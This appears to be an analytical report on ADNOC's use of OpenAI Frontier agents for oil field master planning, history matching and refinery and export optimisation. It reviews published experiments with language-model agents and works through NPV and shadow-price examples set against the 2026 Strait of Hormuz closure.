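In its launch post, OpenAI promises customers faster rollouts because many applications can share the same context. This is most plausible for the customer databases and ticketing tools the post mentions, which thousands of companies use. Reservoir simulators are less common, so ADNOC and OpenAI may have to write the connector themselves, decide what the agent may change, and test that pressure values are not read in the wrong unit.

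According to JPT, ENERGYai was to use OSDU, an industry framework that puts data about underground rock into a common form. ADNOC's press release, as relayed by B.T., presents Frontier as a supplement to ENERGYai. If engineers have already cleaned up the well records for ENERGYai, they may not have to repeat that work for Frontier. But OSDU will not help much with the refinery plans and tanker schedules that ADNOC also wants agents to use.

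Dependence on one supplier is another risk. Frontier accepts agents from other companies and uses open standards, so ADNOC should be able to keep many of its connectors if it leaves. The agents' memories, test results and permissions could be harder to move, because Frontier would have shaped them. ADNOC can reduce the risk by keeping its own copies of its tests and written instructions, and by occasionally running the same planning task on a competitor's model. Microsoft is an obvious candidate, because ADNOC agreed to develop agents with it in November 2025.

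ADNOC is valuable to OpenAI for more than its fees. In TechTarget's article, the analyst Mark Beccue argued that OpenAI still had to convince companies that it could deliver business-grade products, while most of its competitors had longer relationships with them. A state oil company that trusts Frontier with its field plans would help OpenAI make that case. Altman was already addressing the wider industry on the day of the signing, saying that AI "is going to transform the economics of the energy world", as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*.

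This should give ADNOC some bargaining power to ask for a lower price, or for OpenAI's best engineers to stay longer. But it also gives both companies a reason to publicise a success and keep quiet about a disappointment, so the first results they announce will need the same scrutiny as the energy producer's 5%.

ADNOC may also help its competitors. OpenAI says its engineers take lessons from customers back to its researchers, who use them to improve the models. If ADNOC's staff spend a year teaching agents to recover from failed simulator runs, the next oil company to buy Frontier might get a better product without doing that work. ADNOC's contract could keep its data and connectors private, but it would be much harder to stop OpenAI's engineers from using what they learned from the failures.

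## Planning an oil field with AI: the method and the experiments

Field master planning means deciding where and when to drill, how to produce each reservoir and which surface facilities to build, all in one plan for the whole field. ADNOC has not published a test of Frontier on this task, but researchers have tested language models and other kinds of AI on parts of it, mostly on small simulated reservoirs. Two of the most informative experiments came out in November 2026, the month of the agreement.

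### How engineers make a field plan

Planning starts with a geological model, which divides the rock into cells. Each cell has a porosity, the share of its volume that is pore space, and a permeability, which measures how easily fluid moves through it. A well gives direct measurements only from a hole about as wide as a dinner plate, and the next well may be a kilometre away. Geologists fill the gap using seismic surveys and their knowledge of how such rock forms. Many versions of the model would fit the same measurements, so geologists build dozens or even hundreds. *Before the First Well*, a JPT paper by engineers mostly from the oil services company Halliburton, explains how planners reduce these to three cases. The field has a 90% chance of holding more oil than the P90 case, a 50% chance of exceeding P50 and a 10% chance of exceeding P10.

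If the field already produces oil, engineers then do history matching, which means running the model over past years and adjusting it until it reproduces the production records. Suppose water reaches a well in 2019 in the model, but the real well began producing water in 2016. A streak of very permeable rock may connect the well to another where the company injects water, or the water may have risen from below. Adding either explanation to the model could make it fit the records, but the right place for the next well depends on which one is true.

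The reservoir simulator solves equations for the pressure and fluids in every cell, moves forward perhaps a month in simulated time, and solves them again. One run on an industrial simulator takes hours to days, according to *Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System* (2026), and a study may need 1,000 to 100,000 runs.

Engineers use these runs to compare layouts: how many wells to drill, where, in what order, and which should inject water or gas to push oil towards the others. Costing and review follow. The table shows roughly how much time each step takes.

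| Step | Computer time | People's time |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering records | Little | Finding old reports, correcting units and well names |
| Geological model | Moderate | Interpreting seismic surveys, deciding where faults run |
| History matching | Heavy | Judging which changes to the rock are believable |
| Wells and facilities | Heavy | Proposing layouts, reading results, sizing plants |
| Costing | Little | Getting estimates from drillers and suppliers |
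| Review | Almost none | Meetings, questions from partners, repeated work |

Some delays fall between the two columns. NVIDIA's *24/7 Simulation Loops* points out that runs often finish at night or while everybody is busy, so a 24-hour job can take several days to produce a decision. After each round, an expert also has to study the results before choosing what to change. NVIDIA calls this the "heuristic pause". The company has a commercial interest here because it sells the hardware for agents that would shorten the pause, but the problem is familiar to people who run simulations.

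### What a good plan maximises

Companies usually compare plans by net present value (NPV), a project's future income minus its costs, with later sums discounted:

NPV = Σₜ (incomeₜ − costsₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ − initial investment

Here t is the time in years and r is the discount rate. At a rate of 8%, $108 earned a year from now is worth $100 today. Since nobody knows which version of the geology is right, planners compute the NPV for each version and take the average.

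The plan with the highest average NPV across reservoir models can differ from the plan that looks best in a single model. Suppose a large development costs $500 million and earns $150 million a year for five years if the reservoir is well connected, but $110 million a year if faults break it up. At a discount rate of 8%, its NPV is $99 million in the first case and minus $61 million in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, the average is $19 million. A smaller development costs $300 million and earns $95 million or $80 million a year in the same two cases. Its average NPV is $49 million, so it is the better choice, even though the large development has the higher NPV if the reservoir is well connected.

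An engineer can do this in a spreadsheet for two plans, but a real field has far too many possible plans. Choosing 20 well sites from 100 candidates allows about 5.4 × 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer running one simulation a second would need about 17 trillion years to try them all. The drilling order also matters, because oil produced earlier is worth more, and 20 wells can be drilled in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Planners therefore need a way to find a good plan after testing only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

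### Optimisers, approximations and agents

An optimiser is a program that searches for good plans by using the results of earlier trials to choose the next ones. Particle swarm optimisation, a common method, starts with a few random plans and simulates each. It then shifts the numbers in every plan partly towards the best version of that plan so far and partly towards the best plan in the group. The method uses no knowledge of geology and treats each well as a pair of coordinates, so it may waste many simulations on sites that an engineer would immediately reject.

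A second approach reduces the computing each trial needs. Researchers run the full simulator many times, then train a fast approximate model on the results. Early versions were simple formulas fitted to a few outputs, such as total oil. Newer ones include neural operators, which learn to turn one whole map into another. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) describes one that uses porosity, permeability and well locations to predict how pressure and fluids will spread through the reservoir.

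*Neural Operators for Mathematical Modeling of Transient Fluid Flow* (2025) reports an approximation a million times faster than the numerical model, which would cut a six-hour run to about 0.02 seconds. The test concerned underground gas storage, and the method still needs a large set of simulations for each new site. JPT also describes training as a significant bottleneck for large, detailed reservoirs when engineers have only one graphics processor.

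Errors in an approximation can also mislead an optimiser. If the training runs never included two wells 100 metres apart, the approximation might predict far too much oil from such a pair, and an optimiser seeking the highest predicted output would choose that pair because of the error. *Physics-Constrained Soft Actor-Critic for Simulator-in-the-Loop Petroleum Reservoir History Matching* (2026) says more generally that these models depend on representative training data and on checks with the full simulator.

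Some researchers skip the search and train a model to propose wells directly. *Transformer-Based Generative Model for Automated Field Development Planning and Optimization* (2026) does this with NPV as the objective on PUNQ-S3, a small public test reservoir. The model's instant proposals came close to those of an optimiser coupled to a full simulator. The speed is useful, but the model reproduces the optimiser's answers rather than improving on them.

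A language-model agent can set up and run all of these tools. It can also propose a layout by reasoning about the reservoir, for instance placing an injector where permeable rock leads to oil that no well has reached. Unlike an optimiser, it can use a note in a drilling report that was never added to the geological model, such as "lost circulation at 2,400 m, suspect fault".

### A language model against a particle swarm

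The experiment closest to ADNOC's aim comes from the research institute of China National Petroleum Corporation, a state oil company. In *Subsurface Model Programming*, Song, Xiang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the complete input file for a slice of SPE10, a public test reservoir from 2001. The slice has 3,000 cells and is one cell thick. Astra had to place two wells that inject water and two that produce oil, and set the pressure at the bottom of each well for five successive two-year periods, a total of 28 numbers (eight coordinates and twenty pressures). The goal was to produce as much oil as possible in ten years, and a production well had to close once water made up 78% of its output.

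After each of Astra's proposals, the researchers ran a simulator and returned the production curves and maps of pressure and fluids. Astra had five attempts. For comparison, the researchers ran a particle swarm under the same rules but with 25 attempts.

| Plan | Oil in ten years, million m³ | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, attempt 1 | 1.375 | Wells too close along a permeable streak; both producers closed within two years |
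| Astra, attempt 2 | 1.569 | Injectors moved apart to the east, producers to the west |
| Astra, attempt 3 | 1.795 | Injectors in opposite eastern corners; water swept diagonally across the reservoir |
| Astra, attempt 4 | 1.704 | One producer moved; water arrived earlier and closed both |
| Astra, attempt 5 | 1.740 | Back to the third layout, with the pressure of one producer changed in stages |
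| Particle swarm, best of first 5 | 1.558 | Injectors in the north, producers near the south and west edges |
| Particle swarm, best of 25 | 1.649 | One producer in poor rock at the western edge, giving about 10% of the oil |

Astra's best plan produced 8.9% more oil than the swarm's, or about 920,000 extra barrels, using a fifth as many simulations. Its first three attempts also look like an engineer's work. The first failed because water took too direct a path through the reservoir, so Astra moved the wells in the next two to prevent this. The last two attempts were worse than the third, so anyone using such an agent should keep the best plan rather than the latest.

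The comparison favors Astra more than it appears to. Twenty-five runs are very few for a particle swarm with 28 numbers to set, and Song and colleagues note that conventional methods usually need hundreds or thousands. Astra's best plan held the injectors at the highest pressure allowed and the producers at the lowest. An engineer could have fixed the pressures at those limits from the start, leaving the swarm only eight coordinates to find. A fairer test would have included a swarm set up this way, a swarm with several hundred runs, and a reservoir engineer with the same five attempts.

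The task also leaves out much of what makes field planning hard. The researchers measured barrels rather than net present value, so oil in year ten was worth as much as oil in year one and injected water cost nothing. Astra planned for a single geology that it could read cell by cell, whereas real planners do not know the rock between their wells. The Olympus challenge of 2018 accounted for this uncertainty by giving every team 50 versions of the same invented field. Astra's advantage could shrink if it had to choose one layout for all 50, because the permeable streak that made a corner a good site in one version might be somewhere else in another.

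Another possible explanation is that Astra already knew the test. Researchers have published work on SPE10 for 25 years, and Astra's training data may well include discussions of where wells do best in it. Song and colleagues partly address this with a separate test on a three-well reservoir they created. Using only the raw input file, Astra correctly identified which pairs of wells had connected rock between them. One pair looked connected because both wells reached the same layer, but that layer contained two separate bodies of sand.

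### Matching a model to past production

Song and colleagues also tested history matching, and those results may matter more to ADNOC because many of its fields have decades of production records. On PUNQ-S3, Astra had one attempt and no software tools. It changed 54 of the reservoir model's 1,761 active cells. The average error in water cut, the share of water in what a well produces, fell from 7.2 to 2.0 percentage points. The model had underestimated the field's total oil by 17.8%, and the change reduced that error to 5.5%. The water match improved at five of the seven wells and worsened at the other two, one of them negligibly.

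The larger test used UNISIM-IV, a public model of a carbonate reservoir. The Bab field is limestone, which is a carbonate, so UNISIM-IV is a better stand-in for Abu Dhabi's reservoirs than a sandstone model would be. It has 533,403 cells, of which 72,267 are active, too many to fit comfortably in a prompt. The researchers used a cheaper AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which wrote programs to examine the results and edit the reservoir model's rock properties. After five rounds, the combined error for the field and its wells had fallen from 38.0% to 11.6%.

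Well P16 shows both the value and the danger of this method. In the original model, water reached the well on day 1,747, more than a year later than in the production record. Sol first made it easier for water to rise from below. The timing still did not fit, so Sol undid that change and strengthened a channel from an injection well, then reduced the pore space along the channel so that water would fill it sooner. Water then arrived on day 1,465, still 107 days late.

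Sol readily dropped the first explanation, as a good engineer would, and the second may be right, but a better match cannot prove it. Song and colleagues acknowledge that different versions of the rock can fit the same production history. They also used all 2,891 days of production for the matching, so the experiment does not test whether the edited model predicts the next year correctly. ADNOC could check the model's predictions against production from years the agents had not seen. It would also want several different matched models from the agents, since a single good match can make the planners too confident.

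Model size remains a concern. JPT lists a paper by ADNOC engineers on a reservoir model with a billion cells, almost 1,900 times as many as UNISIM-IV. An agent can write programs that pick out the relevant parts of such a model, as Sol did, so it need not read every cell. But it has to wait for the simulator, and testing each wrong idea would take far more computer time on a model that large.

### Mistakes in setting up the runs

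The quality of an oil field plan depends on the simulations behind it, and a language model can make unnoticed errors in the input files. Researchers at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, studied this problem with JutulGPT, an agent that turns written requests into simulations. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (Lie, Møyner and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the agent ran on the older GPT-5.2. A user requested a dome-shaped reservoir with three uneven layers, four injection wells and three production wells. The agent asked about the missing details, wrote the program, repaired it after several failed runs, and completed a ten-year simulation with 300,000 cells.

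The researchers then had the agent describe its model in three ways: as detailed instructions for rebuilding it, as a technical report and as a short text for a journal. Three new agents each received one description and rebuilt the reservoir. All three versions ran without errors, but they did not match the original. *Talking to your simulator* (Lie, Torben and colleagues, 2026) traces one difference to a default setting. The original agent had used a function that made the fluids compressible, but it had not chosen this deliberately, so the assumption was missing from its log and from all three descriptions. Two of the new agents treated the fluids as incompressible. In their models, water flowed under the oil and along the most permeable rock, while in the original, water and oil mixed in a more complicated pattern.

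This could easily mislead a field planner. If an agent models plan A with compressible fluids and plan B with incompressible ones, the NPVs will differ even if the wells are equally good. Human teams have the same problem. SINTEF's researchers had helped organise a comparison in which 18 teams simulated the same carbon dioxide storage problem from what was meant to be a complete description, and the results still varied substantially. One advantage of an agent is that a company can make it print every setting the simulator used, including the defaults, and compare the lists automatically.

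In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) measured how much such precautions help. Their team at Stanford made 80 attempts to set up carbon dioxide storage simulations, which involve much of the same physics as oil production. The share of inputs with a valid structure rose from 5 of 20 to all 20 when the simulator's current documentation and working examples were provided. But a valid structure did not ensure that the simulation was the one the user had asked for. All 20 attempts passed the final checks only when ordinary programs with fixed rules did all the input preparation.

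Repairs can also introduce errors. During development, a language model rewrote an input file to remove some warnings and deleted the instruction that made the simulation advance, so the simulator finished without computing a single time step. Taverniers and colleagues now allow only small edits to a supplied file and check that each one leaves the working parts unchanged. ADNOC should likewise use ordinary code to convert units and calculate starting pressures, and use the agent for work that needs interpretation, such as an ambiguous request or an unfamiliar error.

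### What oil companies have managed so far

India's Oil and Natural Gas Corporation (ONGC) has used an AI agent to cut months of work to hours. In JPT's *An Agentic AI Framework for Large-Scale Well Modeling of Offshore Field Developments*, an ONGC engineer describes the agent, which builds computer models of individual wells. Each model predicts how much a well will flow at different pressures and can take an engineer several hours to build and adjust. The agent processed about 600 wells overnight, which ONGC estimates saved more than 700 hours of work. In a second project, it ran 370 tests of different pipe sizes in under an hour. Engineers rebuilt some of the models by hand and found that they agreed with the agent's.

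Those figures are the company's own, and the overnight run excludes preparation time. The team first standardised units, names and survey records, wrote a library of functions for the simulator and set rules for checking data. ONGC then repeated nearly the same task 600 times. Automation works best on that kind of repetition, but a field plan involves more varied decisions. The agent also ran on a small language model, so ADNOC may not need OpenAI's most expensive models for the repetitive part of the job.

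In an example closer to planning, NVIDIA had agents place 30 wells in Brugge, another invented test field, to maximise NPV. One agent proposed how to run the optimiser, a second criticised the proposal, and others monitored the jobs and analysed the results. The agents began with broad searches and later narrowed them. NVIDIA does not give the NPV they reached or compare it with that of an optimiser running alone, so the example shows that agents can manage the work but not that they find better plans.

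General knowledge of petroleum engineering was a weak point for models earlier in 2026. *PetroBench* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, on 1,200 questions. The three best scored 72% to 74% overall, and no model got more than 65.3% of the multiple-choice questions right. Scores were lower in reservoir engineering than in production engineering. OpenAI's GPT-6 models are newer, so the models ADNOC uses will probably be better than these scores suggest. A simulator can also catch some mistakes that a written exam cannot, because a badly planned well will produce little oil in the simulation. It will not correct a wrong cost for steel or a misunderstanding of who owns a pipeline.

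ADNOC intends to use AI to choose pipelines and processing plants, schedule rigs, and plan several stacked reservoirs together. None of these experiments included any of those tasks. The evidence that agents can do useful reservoir engineering is good and improving quickly, but there is not yet a direct test of whether they can produce a complete master plan.

### Can months become hours?

ADNOC hopes to produce a complete development plan in hours, Stanciuc reported. The computing alone can come close to that. If planners compare 200 layouts on 50 versions of the geology, they need 10,000 simulations. At six hours each, with 250 running at once, these would take ten days. A fast approximation of the simulator could cut this to about 33 hours: a day to train it on 1,000 full simulations, less than three hours to score all 10,000 combinations at one second each, and six hours to check the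 best five layouts on every version of the geology with the full simulator.

These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a company with plenty of computers could already finish its simulations in a week or two. If its plans still take months, people probably spend most of that time assembling data, setting up runs, reading results and discussing what to try next. The strongest argument for ADNOC's choice of language-model agents over another faster simulator is that agents can take on some of this work.

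Some of this time cannot be saved because some steps need the results of earlier ones. Five rounds like Astra's would take at least 30 hours with a six-hour simulator. Somebody also has to decide whether the geological versions cover the real possibilities. The engineers in JPT write that an AI agent "cannot recognize missing geological concepts" or unrealistic economic assumptions. If every version treats a fault as sealed but oil leaks across it, a thousand extra simulations will repeat the same mistake. The engineers' claim seems a little too absolute for a language model, which might notice the leak in an old pressure report if it had access to the report and a reason to look.

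AI could therefore plausibly draft a plan within hours for a field with clean records, finished geological models and working connections to the simulator, but not for one whose records are still on paper.

### What faster planning is worth

If faster planning brings a project with an NPV of $1 billion forward by six months and nothing else changes, every cost and payment comes six months earlier. At a discount rate of 8%, this multiplies the NPV by 1.08^0.5, or about 1.039, for a gain of $39 million.

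ADNOC would earn that money only if planning was what was delaying the project. If the drilling rig was going to be busy for the next six months anyway, finishing the plan early would gain nothing. If the rig could come two months sooner, the gain would be about $13 million. ADNOC might also have gained the same benefit by starting the old planning process earlier, while crews were still working on the previous project.

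The quality of a plan can easily matter more than how quickly it is finished. A hurried plan that lowers the project's NPV by 3.8% would cancel the $39 million gained by saving six months, and a plan that is 4% better would be worth slightly more than that time saving. In Song and colleagues' test, Astra's best layout produced 31% more oil than its first. Gains would be much smaller on a real field with experienced engineers, but comparing more plans still looks more valuable than finishing one quickly.

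### Data, partners and rigs

Data is the most likely bottleneck in the planning itself. *ADNOC’s agentic AI moment*, an article by ADIPEC, the conference where ADNOC signed the agreement, says that data, more than the models, is usually the bottleneck for AI agents. The consultant Satyam Priyadarshy wrote in JPT that the industry was taking more than seven years to introduce OSDU, the common format for underground data. He expected agents to be running an oil field within two years, which is hard to reconcile with that pace because the agents would need much of the same data. A master plan also needs data on pipeline capacities, maintenance histories and costs.

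Partner approval could take up much of the time that agents save. Foreign companies that hold a share of a field may want their own engineers to examine a plan before they pay for it. If an agent compares 200 layouts in two days, a partner could reasonably ask why it rejected 199 of them, and the answer may take weeks to check. ADNOC could speed up the review by giving partners the same simulator files and letting them run their own cases, although some will be reluctant to rely on ADNOC's agents for the comparison.

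Rigs look less likely to be a general limit, at least if ADNOC Drilling is right that it can deliver whatever capacity its parent needs, though a particular field may still have to wait for a suitable offshore rig. Construction takes longer. The Culled Criterion's *ADNOC Deploys OpenAI Frontier at ADIPEC* (2026), from a site with AI-assisted staff, reports that ADNOC took the investment decision on the Ruwais Diyab gas project in November 2026 and that production will start in 2029. On a project like this, a few months of planning are a modest part of the wait, and compressors or a gas plant may take years to arrive under any plan.

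Faster planning should help more in fields where rigs are already drilling. Engineers learn something about the rock from each new well, and the best site for the next one may change. If a well takes six weeks and a revised plan takes four months, the rig will drill almost three more wells before the new plan is ready. If the revision took two days, ADNOC could move the next well, as long as its partners had already agreed how far engineers may move a well without a new approval.

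## Putting a value on oil before it is produced

Every field plan assumes a price for oil that the company won't sell for years. In the second use of Frontier that EconoTimes describes, the agents' continually updated market forecasts would replace that fixed assumption. ADNOC's post on X, quoted by Webindia123, mentions "capital" decisions alongside operational and commercial ones, so the forecasts could also influence which plants and pipelines ADNOC builds.

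The value of oil still underground depends partly on whether a refinery or tanker will have room for it, which ADNOC's staff can usually find out. It also depends on what buyers will pay next month or in ten years, which nobody knows. AI agents could help a lot with checking capacity even if they were no better than anyone else at predicting prices.

### How companies do this now

Refinery planners use linear programming, in which a program called a solver finds the most profitable plan, often within minutes. The method treats every relationship as proportional, so twice as much crude gives twice as much diesel. This is only approximately true of real refineries, so planners adjust the numbers and run the solver again.

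Ships are harder to plan for because a tanker either arrives or doesn't. Suppose an export terminal has tank space for another 200,000 barrels and receives 50,000 a day. The tanks will be full in four days, so if the next tanker is six days away, the field has to hold back 100,000 barrels, however high the oil price is. Schedulers can use mixed-integer programming, which adds yes-or-no choices to linear programming, but large problems can take hours to solve, so many schedulers rely on spreadsheets and experience.

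### The average barrel and the marginal barrel

Suppose a field can produce 150,000 barrels a day. A refinery takes 100,000 of them at a net value of $72 each, and the company exports the rest at $68. Neither figure includes the cost of producing the oil. With x barrels refined and y exported each day, the problem is:

maximise 72x + 68y

subject to x + y ≤ 150,000 and x ≤ 100,000

The best plan fills the refinery and exports 50,000 barrels. It brings in $10.6 million a day, or $70.67 for the average barrel.

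Engineers now propose new wells that would produce oil for $69 a barrel. Measured against the average, each barrel appears to earn $1.67. But the refinery is already full, so every extra barrel must be exported for $68, at a loss of $1. On 10,000 barrels a day, the company would expect to gain about $16,700 a day but would lose $10,000.

The $68 is the shadow price of the field's production limit, which is the gain from raising that limit by one barrel. The refinery's capacity limit has a shadow price of $72 − $68 = $4, because one more barrel of capacity would let the company refine a barrel that it now exports. Multiplying each limit by its shadow price and adding the results gives the total income, 150,000 × $68 + 100,000 × $4 = $10.6 million. The same is true of linear programs in general. Planners can use shadow prices to see how much each bottleneck matters.

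Shadow prices are valid only for changes that leave the same limits in force. Expanding the refinery by 50,000 barrels a day would let it take the field's whole output, and any further capacity would be worth nothing.

A very large exporter also has to consider how its own sales affect the price. Suppose ADNOC exports 3 million barrels a day, and exporting another 100,000 would lower the price by 10 cents a barrel. It would lose $300,000 a day on the oil it already sells, or $3 for each extra barrel. Each extra barrel would then be worth $65 rather than $68. An agent that treated the market price as fixed would recommend too much production.

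### Coordinating with prices instead of one giant model

Shadow prices also let separate teams coordinate without sharing all their data. Suppose two fields each produce 80,000 barrels a day and compete for the same 100,000 barrels of refinery capacity. A barrel from field A is worth $72 at the refinery and $68 abroad, while a barrel from field B is worth $73 at the refinery and $70 abroad.

The group earns more by refining A's oil first, because refining adds $4 to a barrel from A and only $3 to one from B. A refinery manager who compares only the refinery values would take B's oil first and earn the group $60,000 a day less, about $22 million a year. The group could get the better result by charging the field managers for refinery space. At $3.50 a barrel, only A's manager would buy any, leaving 20,000 barrels of capacity empty. At $3, A's manager would still buy all the space A can use,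 and B's would be willing to fill the rest.

Agents could do this for many shared facilities at once, raising the price of a crowded pipeline and lowering that of an empty tank until the plans fit together. The field's agent would need to see the price of refinery space but not the refinery's contracts, which would help ADNOC keep commercial information away from its foreign partners. Researchers already split large planning problems into parts. *Reinforcement Learning-Driven Plant-Wide Refinery Planning Using Model Decomposition* (2025) does this for a whole refinery and adds a program that learns by trial and error.

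### Selling now or later

The company can also leave a barrel in the ground. If it could sell the barrel for $70 today or $80 in a year, and it discounts future money at 8% a year, the later sale is worth $80 / 1.08 = $74.07 today. Before production costs, that is $4.07 more than selling now, so the company should wait.

This assumes the company can produce the extra barrel next year. If its wells will be running at full capacity then, the barrel may have to wait until the field begins to decline. $70 received in 20 years would be worth only $15 today. A company with no spare capacity should therefore rarely hold oil back to wait for a slightly higher price next year. ADNOC probably does have spare capacity, so it can choose when to sell.

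ADNOC may not want to act on every new forecast. If extra oil costs $69 a barrel and the estimate of its value moves between $68.90 and $69.10, an agent could recommend opening the wells on Monday and closing them on Tuesday. Each change takes work and can disturb the flow of oil and water underground. A sensible rule would be to change production only when the expected gain clearly exceeds the cost of the change.

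### Can language models write the calculations?

To use a solver, somebody has to turn a description of the business into equations. Language models can do this, though they made many mistakes in the tests published up to early 2026. *OPT-Engine* (2026) notes that in earlier research even small language models scored above 95% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but accuracy was below 50% on the hardest benchmark for writing optimisation models. Accuracy was also low on IndustryOR, a set of realistic business problems that require fairly simple equations.

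OpenAI's GPT-6 models will probably score higher, but part of the difficulty is identifying every limit that matters. If a model left out the refinery's capacity in the example above, the solver would run without errors but assign all 150,000 barrels to the refinery and calculate an incorrect income of $10.8 million.

Several newer systems check their own output. *Harnessing LLMs with Direction-Scope Control for Combinatorial Solver Refinement* (2026) describes OptiMUS, which runs its own code and uses the outcome to find and repair errors. This works well when the code crashes or the plan is impossible. It is less likely to catch a missing limit, because the plan still looks possible. A planner could catch the omission by asking how much crude the refinery will receive.

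A correct model can also be too slow, which is the problem *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) addresses. A modeler can often write the same yes-or-no choice in several ways, and the solver may take seconds with one and hours with another. An overnight run might be acceptable for next month's refinery plan, but not for a trader with 20 minutes to accept a cargo.

ADNOC can avoid much of this risk because it doesn't need agents to write its refinery model from scratch. Its planners presumably have models that they have corrected over many years. An agent could do the much easier job of changing the inputs, running the solver and explaining the result. Someone still has to decide how the models connect, for example how a late tanker should change the production forecast. *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026) treats this division of work between people and agents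 as an open research question.

*Agentic AI Orchestration of Heterogeneous Economic Models* (2026) may be the published work closest to ADNOC's plan. It uses agents to run several economic models and compare scenarios for an energy crisis, with the closure of the Strait of Hormuz as the test case. The models cover subjects as different as oil prices, crop yields and the semiconductor industry. The paper is good evidence that agents can pass results between unlike models, but weaker evidence that they can serve ADNOC's purpose, because modelling a national economy is a different problem from choosing which wells to slow.

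### How well can AI forecast oil prices?

An oil price forecast has to beat two simple alternatives. One is to assume that the price will stay where it is, and the other is to use the futures price, which traders agree on today for later delivery. Both are hard to beat because the market price already reflects most of what traders know. If ADNOC's agents could reliably do better, ADNOC Trading could make money from their forecasts without producing more oil.

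Unlike older forecasting programs, language models can read the news. *Beyond Polarity* (2026) uses them to extract several kinds of sentiment from text, and concludes that these measures can improve forecasts of the weekly change in the price of US crude futures. A slightly better forecast for next week could help a trader, but it is little use for estimating the price in 2040, when a well that ADNOC plans today may still be producing.

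*Can News Predict the Direction of Oil Price Volatility?* (2025) instead examines whether price swings will grow or shrink. Such a forecast could be useful even to someone who doesn't know which way the price will go. If an agent forecast larger swings, it might suggest keeping more tank space free so that ADNOC could hold oil back during a week of low prices.

A fair test would also include programs trained only on sequences of numbers. *LEAF* (2026) compares 16 language models with two such programs on commodity and share prices, the weather and news events. ADNOC could run the same kind of test on Murban prices and refinery margins, then use whichever method performed best on each.

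Official forecasters have struggled too. During the Hormuz crisis, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) cut its forecast of 2026 oil demand, according to *EIA Sees Weak Global Oil Demand Limiting Price Spike from Hormuz Disruption* (Schuler, 2026). *Fueling Inflation Risks* (2026) found that the US Federal Reserve's staff included an oil price scenario among their alternative forecasts in six of the 15 years from 2005 to 2019. They did not include one in 2014, when the price of Brent crude roughly halved.

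*Fueling Inflation Risks* takes a more promising approach. Its model starts from a given path for oil inventories and produces a range of possible prices instead of a single figure. Inventories absorb a shortage at first, but once they run out, only a price rise can close the gap between supply and demand, and the risk of an extreme price increases sharply. An agent that extended last month's gentle trend would miss this increase in risk.

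### The Strait of Hormuz as a test

The strait closed to most shipping after the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Gulf producers, including the UAE, had to shut in output (close working wells). In July, shut-ins across the Middle East still averaged 5.5 million barrels a day, according to EIA figures in *Oil disruptions from Iran war to continue through next year, US says* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

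Several sources give estimates of the oil flow through the Strait of Hormuz. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) gives each month's flow as a share of the pre-war level, which was 16.1 million barrels a day of crude and condensate, a very light oil. FleetLeaks' *Hormuz Strait Oil Throughput Falls to 54% of Prewar Levels* (2026) reports weekly data from the cargo-tracking company Kpler, and International Business Times' *Oil Exports Through Hormuz Hit Wartime High Of 11.4 Million Barrels Daily* (2026) gives a separate figure for November.

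| Period in 2026 | Oil through the strait, million barrels a day | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| March | 1.9 | *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* |
| April to June | 4.9 | Fitzgerald |
| June | 6.7 | *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* |
| Week to 11 November | 8.3 | FleetLeaks |
| Reported 18 November | 11.4 | International Business Times |
| Week to 24 November | 9.3 | FleetLeaks |

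The recovery is clear, but the November figures don't fit together well. Exports may have jumped and fallen back within two weeks, or the sources may count different things. Kpler's pre-war figure is 17.1 million barrels a day rather than 16.1 million, and *Agentic AI Orchestration of Heterogeneous Economic Models* puts the oil flow stopped by the closure at about 20 million. The latest weekly flow is 54% of Kpler's figure but 46% of the 20 million figure. An agent that took its baseline from one source and its current flow from another could report a change that didn't happen.

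Counting ships would be even more misleading. *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (Schuler, 2026) reported that vessel traffic was still about 65% below its pre-war level in mid-November. Yet Gulf crude exports had already passed three-quarters of their pre-war level in September, according to International Energy Agency figures in EconoTimes' *Severe Hormuz Shipping Threat Tests Gulf Oil Export Recovery* (2026). Pipelines that bypass the strait explain part of the difference.

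### What a closure does to the value of a barrel

In the earlier example, the company could export as much as it liked. Suppose a closure limits exports to 30,000 barrels a day. The refinery still takes 100,000, so the company can sell only 130,000 of the 150,000 barrels the field could produce.

| One more barrel a day of | Normal value | Value with exports limited to 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Field production | $68 | $0 |
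| Refinery capacity | $4 | $72 |
| Export capacity | $0 | $68 |

The values for refinery and export capacity in the last column do not subtract the cost of producing the extra oil. Extra production capacity is now worth nothing because there is nowhere to send another barrel, and it would still be worth nothing if the export price rose to $120. Brent touched about $126 on 30 April, according to *Agentic AI Orchestration of Heterogeneous Economic Models*, when very little of the Gulf's oil could get out. An agent that valued ADNOC's unproduced oil from the world price alone would have recommended more drilling at the wrong time.

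With exports limited, the refinery has become far more important. Closing it for a 30-day overhaul would normally cost $12 million, because the company could export the oil for $4 a barrel less. Now the same overhaul would hold back $216 million of sales. Much of that income would come later, since the oil stays underground, but the company would still want to postpone the work. The maintenance team can see this without forecasting a price, provided it learns quickly that the tankers have stopped.

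This is where agents look most useful. On the first day of a closure, they could compare the space left in the tanks with the capacity of the Fujairah pipeline, work out which wells a pause would harm least, and find every overhaul that should be rescheduled. People can do this too, but it may take them several days of meetings.

Rerouting has already recovered a good deal of oil. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* estimates that the disruption up to 15 August was equivalent to 4.21 months of complete closure when measured by the oil passing through the strait, but 2.69 months when measured by what Gulf exporters delivered after using other routes. The two measures have different starting points, so only part of the gap is a gain from rerouting. Exporters rerouted this oil without Frontier, so ADNOC's agents would have to improve on what experienced schedulers had already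 done.

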